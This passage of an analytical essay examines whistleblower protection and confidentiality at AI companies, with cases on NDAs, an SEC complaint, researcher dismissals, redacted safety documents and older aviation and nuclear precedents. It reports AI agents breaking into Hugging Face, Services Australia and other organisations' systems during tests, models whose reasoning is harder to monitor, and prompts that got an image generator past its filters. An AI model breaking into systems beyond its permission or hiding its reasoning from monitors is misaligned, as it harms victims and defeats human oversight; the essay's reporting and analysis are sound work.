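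xAI had less success against the company that it accused of benefiting. It sued OpenAI in September 2025, and Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 with permission to try again. The complaint described what employees had done before joining OpenAI but gave no adequate reason to believe that OpenAI had acquired or used the secrets, or had encouraged anyone to steal them. She dismissed the case for good in June. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she is quoted as reasoning that a different ruling could expose employers to liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work".

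LawAI's concern has some support, because a company that secretly uses a stolen method may escape liability under trade secret law. Beck Reed Riden point out that even the people who build AI models can't fully explain how they work, so an outsider would struggle to trace one stolen file to one ability. Courts have sometimes inferred use from suspiciously fast progress. In a 2019 case about self-driving cars, a company's former chief executive had founded a competitor. Ten weeks after another employee left the first company, the competitor demonstrated driving abilities that an expert testified it could not have developed independently. AI companies release new capabilities so often that a sudden improvement is weaker evidence that one of them used a stolen method.

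Even without a whistleblower law, a company can get a competitor's methods by recruiting its engineers and benefiting from their experience, and it takes little risk if it never asks for files. Protecting confidential safety reports would not make this easier, but immunity for disclosures to anyone would, because it would remove the threat of legal action against the engineers themselves, which is now the most effective restraint.

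### When a warning improves security

Insiders can also report that their employer is failing to protect its secrets. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. From a forum where employees discussed the company's technology, the hacker took details of its design, which is the kind of information that can be written down in a paragraph. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

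OpenAI's executives told employees and the board about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. According to the newspaper, they reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but nobody outside the company could check. The newspaper's report did not help the hacker, who already knew about the breach, and it described no weakness that others could exploit. Officials and competitors did learn from it that someone had hacked a leading AI company.

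Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments, especially China's, from stealing its secrets. He shared it with board members after a security incident. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024.

Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagree about why he was fired. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI's human resources department had formally warned him over the memo. He said that when OpenAI fired him, it told him the memo was a major reason he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was a leak. He had sent three outside researchers a document about preparing for advanced AI, and he said he had removed anything sensitive first. He said the confidential information OpenAI identified in the document was a reference to planning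 for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028.

OpenAI told the New York Times that it appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". It disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the 2023 intrusion and informed the board before he joined. No court has assessed either account.

The memo and the document would raise different legal questions. The memo stayed inside the company and concerned the protection of secrets. The federal bill might protect a similar memo, because it covers warnings about weaknesses that could let outsiders steal weights or algorithmic secrets. The bill would not protect sending a planning document to outside researchers. If an employer dismisses someone who has done both, it can cite the document as its reason, and a court then has to decide whether the document or the memo was the real reason.

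It is unknown whether the memo made OpenAI safer, but the episode is a reason to doubt that silence always helps security. Managers may play down a weakness because fixing it is expensive or slows the work. If employees are afraid to contradict them, the weakness remains and a thief could find it. Transformer argues that whistleblowing is probably the only way for outsiders to learn whether a company's cybersecurity is effective. Outside audits could also reveal this, but only if companies accept them and let auditors see enough to judge.

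### Copying documents as evidence

An employee who reports a danger may need evidence to be believed, but copying it may look like theft. American courts have no single rule on such copying, though many ask whether it was reasonable.

Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at the San Diego bank BofI, copied bank documents, reported suspected wrongdoing to federal regulators and sued for retaliation in 2015. The bank countersued over the documents. In February 2017 a federal judge allowed Erhart to pursue the defence that public policy protected what he had done. Erhart said that he had taken only material related to his allegations and feared that the bank might destroy evidence. Under the ruling in *Erhart v. BofI*, a confidentiality agreement did not automatically defeat a whistleblower who had copied documents, but he still had to justify the copying.

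Courts are less likely to protect employees who take too much. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the federal appeal court that covers California refused to excuse an employee who had copied nearly 11 gigabytes of files for a fraud case, because it regarded the copying as indiscriminate. Even if the law allowed an exception, the court reasoned, she would have to explain why removing those particular documents was reasonably necessary. Her files were about a hundredth of the size of the one-terabyte model, so an employee who copied model weights as "evidence" would be in a very weak position.

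Another federal appeal court set out a more detailed test in *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), a discrimination case. It looked at how the employee had obtained the documents, who received them, what they contained and why she handed them over. It also considered the employer's privacy policy and whether she could have preserved the evidence without violating that policy. These factors would favour the tester in the bioweapons example if she copied a single evaluation report she had written and gave it to a regulator, but would count against her if she downloaded the whole collection of test questions and answers.

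A test of this kind sensibly separates gathering evidence from theft, but a court applies it only after the employee has taken the risk. Immunity can also come late. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee who had given company documents to his lawyer relied on the new federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets. The court refused to end the case early because he had not yet established the facts that would entitle him to immunity.

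An employee can reduce the risk by describing documents instead of copying them. She could give an official the title, date and location of a test report and let the agency demand it from the company. This works if the agency has the power to demand documents and the company has not deleted them. If the danger doesn't involve a violation of the law, the agency may not have that power. A legislature that wants employees to leave documents where they are would therefore need to let the agency order the company to preserve them and hand them over.

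### News of a rival's progress

Some information helps competitors even though it contains no method. If an employee reveals that her company has a much more capable model than anyone outside suspected, others may conclude that they have to hurry. Likewise, a rival could have learned from the planning date in Aschenbrenner's document how fast OpenAI expected to move.

There is a theoretical argument for taking this risk seriously. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can skimp on safety to go faster, and a disaster becomes more likely the more the winner has skimped. In the model, the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see what it would gain by skimping on safety.

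The model leaves out regulators and the public, who could respond to the news by slowing the race. Safety disclosures are usually meant to prompt such a response. Ignorance of a rival's progress can also drive a race. In the late 1950s many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and this supposed "missile gap" added to the pressure for a larger American arsenal.

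How much a disclosure tells competitors depends on what they already know. Companies advertise their progress and publish test scores when they release a model, so a warning about a released model reveals little more about that progress. The risk is greater with an unreleased model. An employee might reduce it by describing the missing safeguard without saying how capable the model is, but the model's capability is often what makes the missing safeguard dangerous. Reporting in confidence to an official would keep the news from rival companies but not from the government, which may be racing other countries and could urge its own developers to go faster.

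## Does confidentiality mainly protect companies from scrutiny?

The best evidence for critics of AI companies' secrecy is the agreement that OpenAI gave departing employees until May 2024. People who signed it promised never to criticise the company or admit that the agreement existed. Kelsey Piper, a Vox reporter, saw a copy and published the terms in a passage that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later spoke out, stood to lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. IT Brew's *Sam Altman says he’s embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs* (2024) explains that this threat was unusual even in the technology industry.

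OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents and that he had not known about it. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, documents leaked a few days later showed that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms. He may have signed them without reading every clause.

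On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. A spokesperson quoted by NBC Los Angeles promised that the company would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing clauses. The promise did not cover mutual clauses, in which the company had also agreed not to criticise the employee.

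OpenAI's email lifted the ban on criticism but not the duty to keep the agreement secret. One former employee noticed that they therefore needed permission to tell anyone about the release, and OpenAI gave it, according to a comment under *Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post lists former employees whose freedom to speak was unclear, including at least 12 who worked on AI policy and six who worked on safety evaluations. Piper replied there that she was confident OpenAI had released nearly everyone, and that she did not know whether all the people on the list had signed. But outsiders could not tell a former employee who had no complaints from one who had promised not to voice them, and some people on the list had jobs that involved judging AI companies.

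### Why security does not justify a ban on criticism

Another former OpenAI employee pointed out in the same LessWrong discussion that NDAs already forbid criticism based on anything a person saw inside the company. The non-disparagement clause therefore added a restriction only on criticism based on public information. That restriction doesn't improve security, because thieves and rivals can already read the same information.

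The clause protected OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI could have replied that an insider's opinion of public facts may still contain a hint. If an engineer who built a safeguard ridicules it after leaving, an attacker might decide that it is worth testing. This attention hazard is real but small, and an engineer who praises an unreleased model gives away at least as much, which the agreement did not forbid. No security reason explains why employees had to hide the agreement itself, since it contained no technical information.

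It is less clear how much criticism the clause prevented. The former employee who explained the overlap with NDAs had signed the agreement, but said that fear of a financial penalty had never affected their decisions and that the clause had not seemed to cover reasonable, factual criticism. They thought other pressures mattered more: the confidentiality agreements, AI companies' informal power to make life harder for a critic's friends and collaborators, and researchers' wish to look like neutral experts. This is only one person's account, and that person had already sold their shares. If the account is typical, abolishing non-disparagement clauses would remove an indefensible rule but produce few new warnings.

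### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 the press obtained a letter from one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American investor protection law. Their law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, summarised it in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, that employees had to give up the rewards Congress created for successful whistleblowers, and that they needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.

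An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The agency first punished a company under this rule in 2015, after the engineering firm KBR told employees to get its lawyers' permission before discussing internal investigations with outsiders. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan paid $18 million for a similar breach. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to fine OpenAI, inspect all its contracts containing an NDA, and make it tell past and present employees about their right to report.

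The alleged consent requirement is more relevant to security than the ban on criticism was, because it covered information that was actually confidential. A company has a legitimate interest in how such material reaches an official, and could ask employees to use an encrypted channel or a named office. But a consent requirement also lets the company decide whether the official receives the material at all. That power does little for security and mostly keeps regulators uninformed.

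OpenAI disputed the allegation and insisted that it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators, Transformer reports. The SEC would not say whether it had received a complaint, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024). In August, Grassley (2024), a Republican senator who has long campaigned for whistleblowers, asked Altman how many requests employees had made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had allowed each one. Many refusals would be strong evidence against OpenAI, but a report of no requests would be harder to interpret, because employees who want to report their employer are unlikely to ask it first.

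Even if the SEC upheld the whole complaint, its rule would cover only possible violations of securities law. A tester who learns that her company has lawfully released a dangerous model would have to show that it had also misled investors for the rule to apply.

### What employees have revealed in public

If companies are right to fear that warnings will leak secrets, some recent warnings should contain secrets. The table lists eight cases from 2024 to 2026. It leaves out Suchir Balaji because he was not warning of a danger to people. Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in October 2024 that the company's use of training data broke copyright law.

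| Who and when | Recipient | Confidential or technical detail | Known harm | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Jones, Microsoft, early 2024 | Senators, a state attorney general, the Federal Trade Commission, Microsoft's board, the press | Kinds of prompt that made an image generator produce violent and sexual pictures | None known | Had earlier told him to delete a public post; later blocked some prompts |
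| *Right to Warn* signatories, June 2024 | The public | None | None known | OpenAI defended its safety record and welcomed debate |
| Anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers, July 2024 | The SEC and Congress; the letter then leaked | Terms of employment contracts | None known | OpenAI denied barring reports to regulators and later published a reporting policy |
| William Saunders, formerly OpenAI, September 2024 | A Senate subcommittee, in public | Past weaknesses in internal security, without a method | None known | None known |
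| Steven Adler, formerly OpenAI, January 2025 | The public, on X | None | None known | None known |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly Anthropic, September 2026 | The public, on social media | None reported | None known | Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development days later |
| Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, formerly OpenAI, October 2026 | OpenAI's board and safety bodies; the public | General concern about models that are harder to monitor | None known from the letter | OpenAI said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information |
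| Coxon, Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, October 2026 | New York City Council, in public | None reported | None known | Companies defended their safety work and were open to some proposals |

Jones revealed the most usable detail, since anyone who read the press reports could try similar prompts on a product Microsoft was selling. But the prompts would have produced offensive pictures rather than a weapon, and Microsoft could block them for everyone at once because it ran the system on its own servers.

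Saunders's disclosure would interest a spy more. He told senators at the hearing that for long periods hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) gives the hearing's date and witnesses. Saunders described the problem in the past tense and gave no method. A foreign intelligence service may still have concluded that OpenAI was worth investigating, but senators would have had trouble judging the company's security without being told that it had failed.

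The other public warnings disclosed almost nothing, which made them less persuasive. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* makes this complaint in its headline about the June 2024 letter, whose signatories called their employers reckless but gave few details. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that Coxon told the New York council he thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, but councillors could not check that forecast against test results.

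The companies were not much more specific. When the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked their representatives to quantify the risk of catastrophe, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know and that even a 1% chance would be unacceptable. Menin said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026). SpaceXAI did not appear despite a subpoena.

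These cases cannot show that broad protection would be safe, because people bound by NDAs may have withheld the riskiest material for fear of being sued. If the law gave them immunity, they might disclose quite different things. Some harm would also go unseen, since a rival that learns something useful from a warning has no reason to announce it. The same legal risk also hides evidence that the public would want, because the most convincing proof of a danger is often confidential too. The table supports a narrower conclusion, that employees can warn the public without giving away hazardous methods, and that protecting these particular warnings would have done little harm to security.

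Employees who reveal more tend to do so anonymously, and even then the details are not always hazardous. Grassley's letter recounts a July 2024 Washington Post article in which OpenAI employees said the company had "squeezed" its safety testing of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. The article concerned deadlines and decisions, which are of no use to an attacker, but an ordinary NDA covers them as fully as it covers source code. Apart from the exit agreements, this case best supports the claim that confidentiality shields companies from scrutiny, because OpenAI had assured the public that it tested carefully and only people bound by confidentiality could say whether it had.

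Anonymous insiders have also questioned whether OpenAI's secrecy achieved much security. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people familiar with the matter, who describe staff warnings to executives and the board that began before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. They said anybody with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. If so, OpenAI was demanding lifelong silence from former employees while leaving its technical secrets open to a large part of its current staff. This made some commercial sense, because open access helps researchers work faster, but it is hard to explain as a security policy. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protecting itself from insiders, criminals and states. According to one of the newspaper's sources, it has since moved a quarter of its production engineers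 to security work.

### When the danger is itself a secret

The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang is the hardest case for both sides. Many current models write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought", which lets people see how the model reached its answer. In 2025 the three had joined researchers from several companies in a paper that called for keeping this reasoning visible. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes what happened when workers at AI companies began discussing designs that reason for longer but write less down.

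In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel with about two dozen members, and by August he and colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Meanwhile, Korbak was working with Greenblatt on an outside investigation of OpenAI's agents, which had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran the investigation.

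On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused" but worried that it could start a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

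OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not punish them for raising safety concerns. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they were accused of mishandling. Greenblatt denies leaking to reporters. Wang says OpenAI gave a separate reason in her case, which was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier. No independent body has ruled on any of these claims.

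The Astra leak, whoever was behind it, contained both a commercial secret and a safety concern, as would a disclosure of the imagined training method that makes a model's reasoning unreadable. Competitors would like to know that the technique works, and the public has a reason to know that the most capable models may be getting harder to supervise. Pachocki's worry about a race is also more than an excuse. Confidentiality here protects a real interest and also spares the company public questions about a dangerous choice. A confidential report would avoid most of the conflict only if the official who received it understood model design and had some power to act.

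OpenAI's handling of the case may have discouraged other reports. Korbak says that colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable, because employees who do not know which message or document led to the dismissals cannot tell what they are still allowed to do. Their safest course is to avoid outside researchers. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for contact between staff and auditors, which would also make leaks easier to identify. In a post quoted by Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI told its critics that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

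Politicians took up the matter quickly. Dwyer told the New York hearing that she had not been involved in the decision, but that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliating for safety reports, according to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. Twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026).

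### What companies publish about themselves

Executives who fear leaks by staff can cite a more recent case than Linwei Ding's. On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom it accuses of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The Indian Express reports that he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him. No court has tested the charges yet. If they are true, OpenAI had good reason to investigate its staff and restrict what they could access, but a ban on criticism would hardly have stopped him.

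Some companies have tried to show that they can handle internal warnings without leaks or reprisals. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, the first major AI company to do so, and in late 2025 Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to publish one. With a published policy, employees can see where to take a concern before they consider contacting a journalist. The Transformer writer, who has worked with many whistleblowers, finds that nearly all of them first tried an official channel and failed.

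Transformer notes that OpenAI's policy gives few details of how the company will protect people who use it, and that reports go through the legal team, which would also defend the company against them. Karl Koch, the founder of the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, wants companies to publish figures on how many reports they receive and what happens to them. These figures would let outsiders see whether a channel works without revealing any secrets. At the time of Transformer's article, OpenAI had not agreed to provide them.

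Koch also says that an AI company he did not name sent his group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish these policies. If his account is accurate, the company used a legal threat to resist a call to publish its complaints procedure, which contains nothing that a thief or a terrorist could use.

Companies have also disclosed dangerous incidents. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack and let METR publish its own. These disclosures are the best evidence against the view that companies use confidentiality mainly to avoid scrutiny. METR's report strongly affected Coxon, who was then still at Anthropic and resigned days after reading how OpenAI's agents had behaved. Outsiders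 working from OpenAI's own records had provided the details that most employees' warnings lack.

OpenAI was slower to reveal another incident. In June 2026 one of its models entered a non-public system at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling*, the model took internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, though OpenAI said the model reached no individual medical records. OpenAI found the intrusion in a review that followed the attack on Hugging Face, so it could not have warned Australia until weeks after the intrusion.

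Anthropic's announcement came at least three months after its earliest incidents, so the comparison favors it less than it first appears to. In both cases, some of the delay may have come from poor monitoring rather than secrecy, since a company cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed. To distinguish poor monitoring from secrecy, an outsider would need to know when staff first learned of the problem. A company can leave that date out of its announcement, but an employee could disclose it.

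A lawsuit suggests that many more incidents stayed private. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 and alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of at least 80 cyber incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Inc. Russia reports that, according to Bonta, OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations that its agents had got into their systems. Most of these incidents had not been public, he said.

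Telling victims before the public can be good security practice, because an announcement could attract other attackers before the victims have repaired the fault. Once they have repaired it, that reason no longer applies. OpenAI responded that it had investigated extensively, notified the affected organisations and published detailed reports, and that Bonta had singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. No court has tested Bonta's allegations.

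Disclosure of such incidents remains partly voluntary. California's SB 53 requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state, but several of its categories apply only if someone has died or been injured. The law may therefore not cover an incident in which an agent breaks into a foreign government's files but hurts nobody.

### Who checks the redactions?

SB 53 also requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety documents. The largest companies must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Developers may redact these documents as needed to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and keep the full text for five years.

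These conditions are better than allowing unexplained redactions. A reader can at least learn whether the company claims to be withholding a commercial method or information that would endanger the public, and because the company must keep the full text, an investigator could later compare the two versions. But the company writes the explanation itself, and nobody has to approve a redaction before publication. If the company redacts an embarrassing test result and cites public safety, a reader cannot find out. The attorney general can investigate, but first needs a reason to doubt the explanation, and an employee who has seen the full text is the person most likely to provide one.

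Bonta's lawsuit shows that even an investigator may struggle to get information from a company. The suit, which rests on public nuisance and unfair competition law rather than SB 53, alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with redacted copies of a few dozen external messages and material that was already public. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to do so. If the complaint is right, the company withheld information from a law enforcement officer who could have received it in confidence, and any trade secret or security justification would have to explain why his office could not be trusted with it.

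Outside auditors offer another check, though companies restrict them too. In October 2026 OpenAI described a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research had worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. *三名被解雇的 OpenAI 安全研究员否认泄密，怀疑因推动 AI 透明度被针对*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, says that nearly half of the final report was redacted and that the auditors had found many security weaknesses in OpenAI's infrastructure.

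A company should keep a list of unrepaired weaknesses from the public. But OpenAI also said that it had repaired the weaknesses and resumed training early in October. A description of a repaired weakness is much less useful to an attacker, unless it reveals how the remaining defences work. Some of the blacked-out passages might therefore be safe to publish already. A rule that each security redaction expires after the repair, unless the company gives reasons for renewing it, would make those passages public.

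The auditors know what OpenAI removed, so they could publish a line on each redaction, giving its general subject and whether they accept the company's reason, without revealing the contents. This would work only if the company could not edit those lines and the auditors were willing to risk not being invited back. An official with a legal right to the full text would not depend on an invitation, but nuclear regulators have found that officials can misuse security labels too.

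Companies are giving auditors more access but still withholding some information. Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff "employee-like access", but told its employees not to share certain categories of information, including model architectures, because of the risk of leaks. OpenAI announced a wider programme with METR, Apollo Research and two other groups. Inc. Russia reports that the programme covers unreleased models, training data and source code, but that Apollo may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI may withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

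Anthropic plausibly has commercial and security reasons for excluding architectures, which are valuable algorithmic secrets. A model's architecture also determines whether people can read its reasoning, the subject of Greenblatt's and Balesni's proposals. An auditor who is not allowed to see the design can still measure how much of a finished model's reasoning is readable, but might not learn that the company is building a less readable successor until that model is nearly ready for use.

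## What happened when security secrecy met whistleblowers in other fields?

Most disputes over secrecy at AI companies are recent and rest on untested claims. Aviation, nuclear power and social media offer older, better-documented cases. In each, an insider warned that a protection was failing, and publicity could have shown a hijacker, a saboteur or a hacker what weakness to exploit.

### Robert MacLean and the cancelled missions

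On 26 July 2003 the US Department of Homeland Security issued a confidential advisory that al Qaeda was planning to hijack passenger flights, perhaps before the end of the summer. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed all its air marshals, who protect flights from hijackers, in person. A few days later it texted Robert MacLean, a marshal stationed in Las Vegas, that all overnight missions from the city were cancelled until early August.

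MacLean thought this was dangerous. As the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), he also thought it was illegal, because a federal statute required a marshal on every flight that presented high security risks. His supervisor told him the agency wanted to save money on hotels. An agent in the department's inspector general's office said nothing could be done. MacLean then told a reporter at MSNBC, which reported that marshals would no longer cover cross-country or international flights. Members of Congress criticised the decision, and the TSA reversed it within 24 hours.

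The agency did not know who had talked until 2004, when MacLean appeared on television in disguise to complain about the marshals' dress code and colleagues recognised his voice. It dismissed him in April 2006 for disclosing "sensitive security information", unclassified material that TSA regulations divided into 18 categories, one of which included details of marshals' deployments and missions.

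There was a good security reason for secrecy, since a hijacker who read the story before the TSA reversed its decision would have learned what sort of flight was unguarded. The reversal made that information out of date within a day, and the Court's opinion mentions no attack that drew on it. But MacLean could not have counted on such a quick response. If the agency had not reversed its decision, the story would have revealed a gap that lasted until early August. His disclosure turned out well partly because one office could close the gap with a single order, which an AI company could not do for model weights that people have already downloaded.

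The federal whistleblower statute protects "any disclosure" that an employee reasonably believes reveals a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so it can cover a conversation with a reporter. It does not protect disclosures of information that an executive order requires officials to keep secret for national defence or foreign affairs, or disclosures "specifically prohibited by law". MacLean did not dispute before the Court that TSA regulations prohibited his disclosure, but he argued that a regulation was not a "law".

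Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for seven of the nine justices, agreed with him. Congress had used the phrase "law, rule, or regulation" nine times in the same section of the statute, including once in the sentence at issue, so its use of "law" alone looked deliberate. The exception for executive orders required action by the President himself, and Roberts thought it would be odd if any agency could create the other exception by regulation. He also reasoned that if regulations counted as law, an agency could escape the statute by issuing a rule against whistleblowing, even though Congress had passed the statute because it did not trust agencies to police their own whistleblowers.

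The government also argued that the Act of Congress behind the regulations itself prohibited the disclosure. That Act told the TSA to make rules against disclosing information if the head of the agency "decides" that disclosure would harm transport security. Roberts replied that the Act left this decision to the agency, so the prohibition came from the agency. As evidence, he cited the government's concession that the Act did not require the TSA to stop an employee from saying that marshals would be absent from important flights, as long as the employee did not say which flights. Congress had not drawn that line in the Act.

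Even while it defended MacLean's dismissal, the government conceded that a general warning about missing guards might be acceptable where a list of flights was not. A similar distinction applies to the imagined memo about a model that helps with biological weapons, between the claim that the safeguards fail and the method for getting around them.

Roberts also distinguished a rule that lets an agency withhold a document from a rule that forbids anyone to disclose it. Under freedom of information law, an agency may often withhold a document and still be free to release it later. By the same reasoning, a law that lets an AI developer redact its safety documents does not by itself forbid an employee to reveal the redacted material, although an NDA might.

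The government's last argument was that protecting people like MacLean would "gravely endanger public safety". It said confidentiality would depend on the judgement of each of the TSA's 60,000 employees, most of whom would not have all the information behind a given security decision. Roberts called these concerns legitimate but said that Congress or the President had to address them. Congress could let the TSA's secrecy rules override the whistleblower statute or exempt the agency from it, as it had exempted the FBI and the CIA, and the President could issue an executive order. The Court therefore never weighed the danger of the disclosure against its benefit, so the ruling is not evidence that such disclosures are safe.

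A tester at an AI company who warns that a model's safeguards are weak may likewise not know that another team has built a better filter. MacLean reduced this risk by asking questions before he disclosed anything. He was told about hotel bills, not about any hidden plan for protecting the flights.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justice Anthony Kennedy. She agreed that a regulation was not a "law", but thought Congress had prohibited the disclosure itself. The Act said that the TSA "shall" make the rules, which normally means that it must. The agency could decide only which information Congress's command covered, a task left to it because no legislature can list in advance every document it wants to keep secret. She pointed out that when Congress first considered these protections in 1978, a Senate report gave an example of a statute that would override them. That statute made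 the head of the CIA responsible for protecting intelligence sources and methods, and it left just as much to an official's judgement. In her view, the Court had left decisions about critical information "to the whims of individual employees".

She also noted that the ruling settled little. Congress could reverse its effect by adding a few words saying that such disclosures "are prohibited", and the federal personnel board still had to determine whether MacLean met the statute's other requirements. SCOTUSblog's headline, *Justices adopt broad view of whistleblower protections in air marshal dispute* (2015), therefore slightly overstates the ruling.

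Legislators writing an AI law must also decide who may define the exceptions. If a statute excluded whatever a company's contracts call confidential, the company could write its own exemption. Roberts thought Congress had refused to give agencies that power. Sotomayor's practical objection is also sound, since no legislature can foresee next year's hazardous methods. A regulator could keep the list of prohibited details up to date, and a court could check whether it had applied the list correctly, as Sotomayor expected courts to do with the TSA. The TSA wrote the secrecy rules and also employed MacLean. An AI regulator would not employ the people whose warnings it restricted, so it would have less reason to silence them, though it might still want to suppress warnings that would embarrass it.

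### The dam above Oconee

The three reactors at the Oconee nuclear station in South Carolina are downstream from the earthen Jocassee Dam. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had known for several years that a dam failure could cause all three to melt down, according to press reports that Lochbaum (2012) discussed in *Is NRC Hiding an American Fukushima?* for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

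In 2010 the NRC assigned one of its engineers, Richard Perkins, to lead a study of what dam failures could do to the country's nuclear plants. Perkins, Bensi and colleagues (2011) completed the *Screening Analysis Report for the Proposed Generic Issue on Flooding* four months after the Fukushima disaster, in which a tsunami flooded a Japanese plant and three reactors melted down. The NRC published only a redacted version. In September 2012 Perkins complained to the agency's inspector general that the NRC had improperly withheld information from the public. He told HuffPost that managers had pressed him almost from the start to leave material out, and that none of what his team had compiled would normally be secret.

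Lawrence Criscione, a risk engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), wrote to its chairman, Allison Macfarlane, on 18 September 2012 and copied in congressional staff. In his covering email, which the NRC later released under the heading *Inadequately Sized Flood Wall at Oconee Nuclear Station*, he warned of a "Fukushima scenario" if a dam failed. A reporter obtained the letter, and HuffPost ran an article about it on 19 October.

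The NRC justified its secrecy by citing the risk of sabotage. A spokesman quoted in HuffPost's *Flood Threat To Nuclear Plants Covered Up By Regulators, NRC Whistleblower Claims* said that the agency had coordinated the redactions with the Department of Homeland Security, the federal energy regulator and the Army Corps of Engineers. An attacker could have learned from the full report that breaching one dam might disable three reactors, which is what Bostrom calls an idea hazard. A detailed drawing of the dam could have shown where to breach it, which is what he calls a data hazard. The drawing was more dangerous because anyone with a map could see that the plant lay below a dam, and Lochbaum illustrated his article with a picture from Google Earth.

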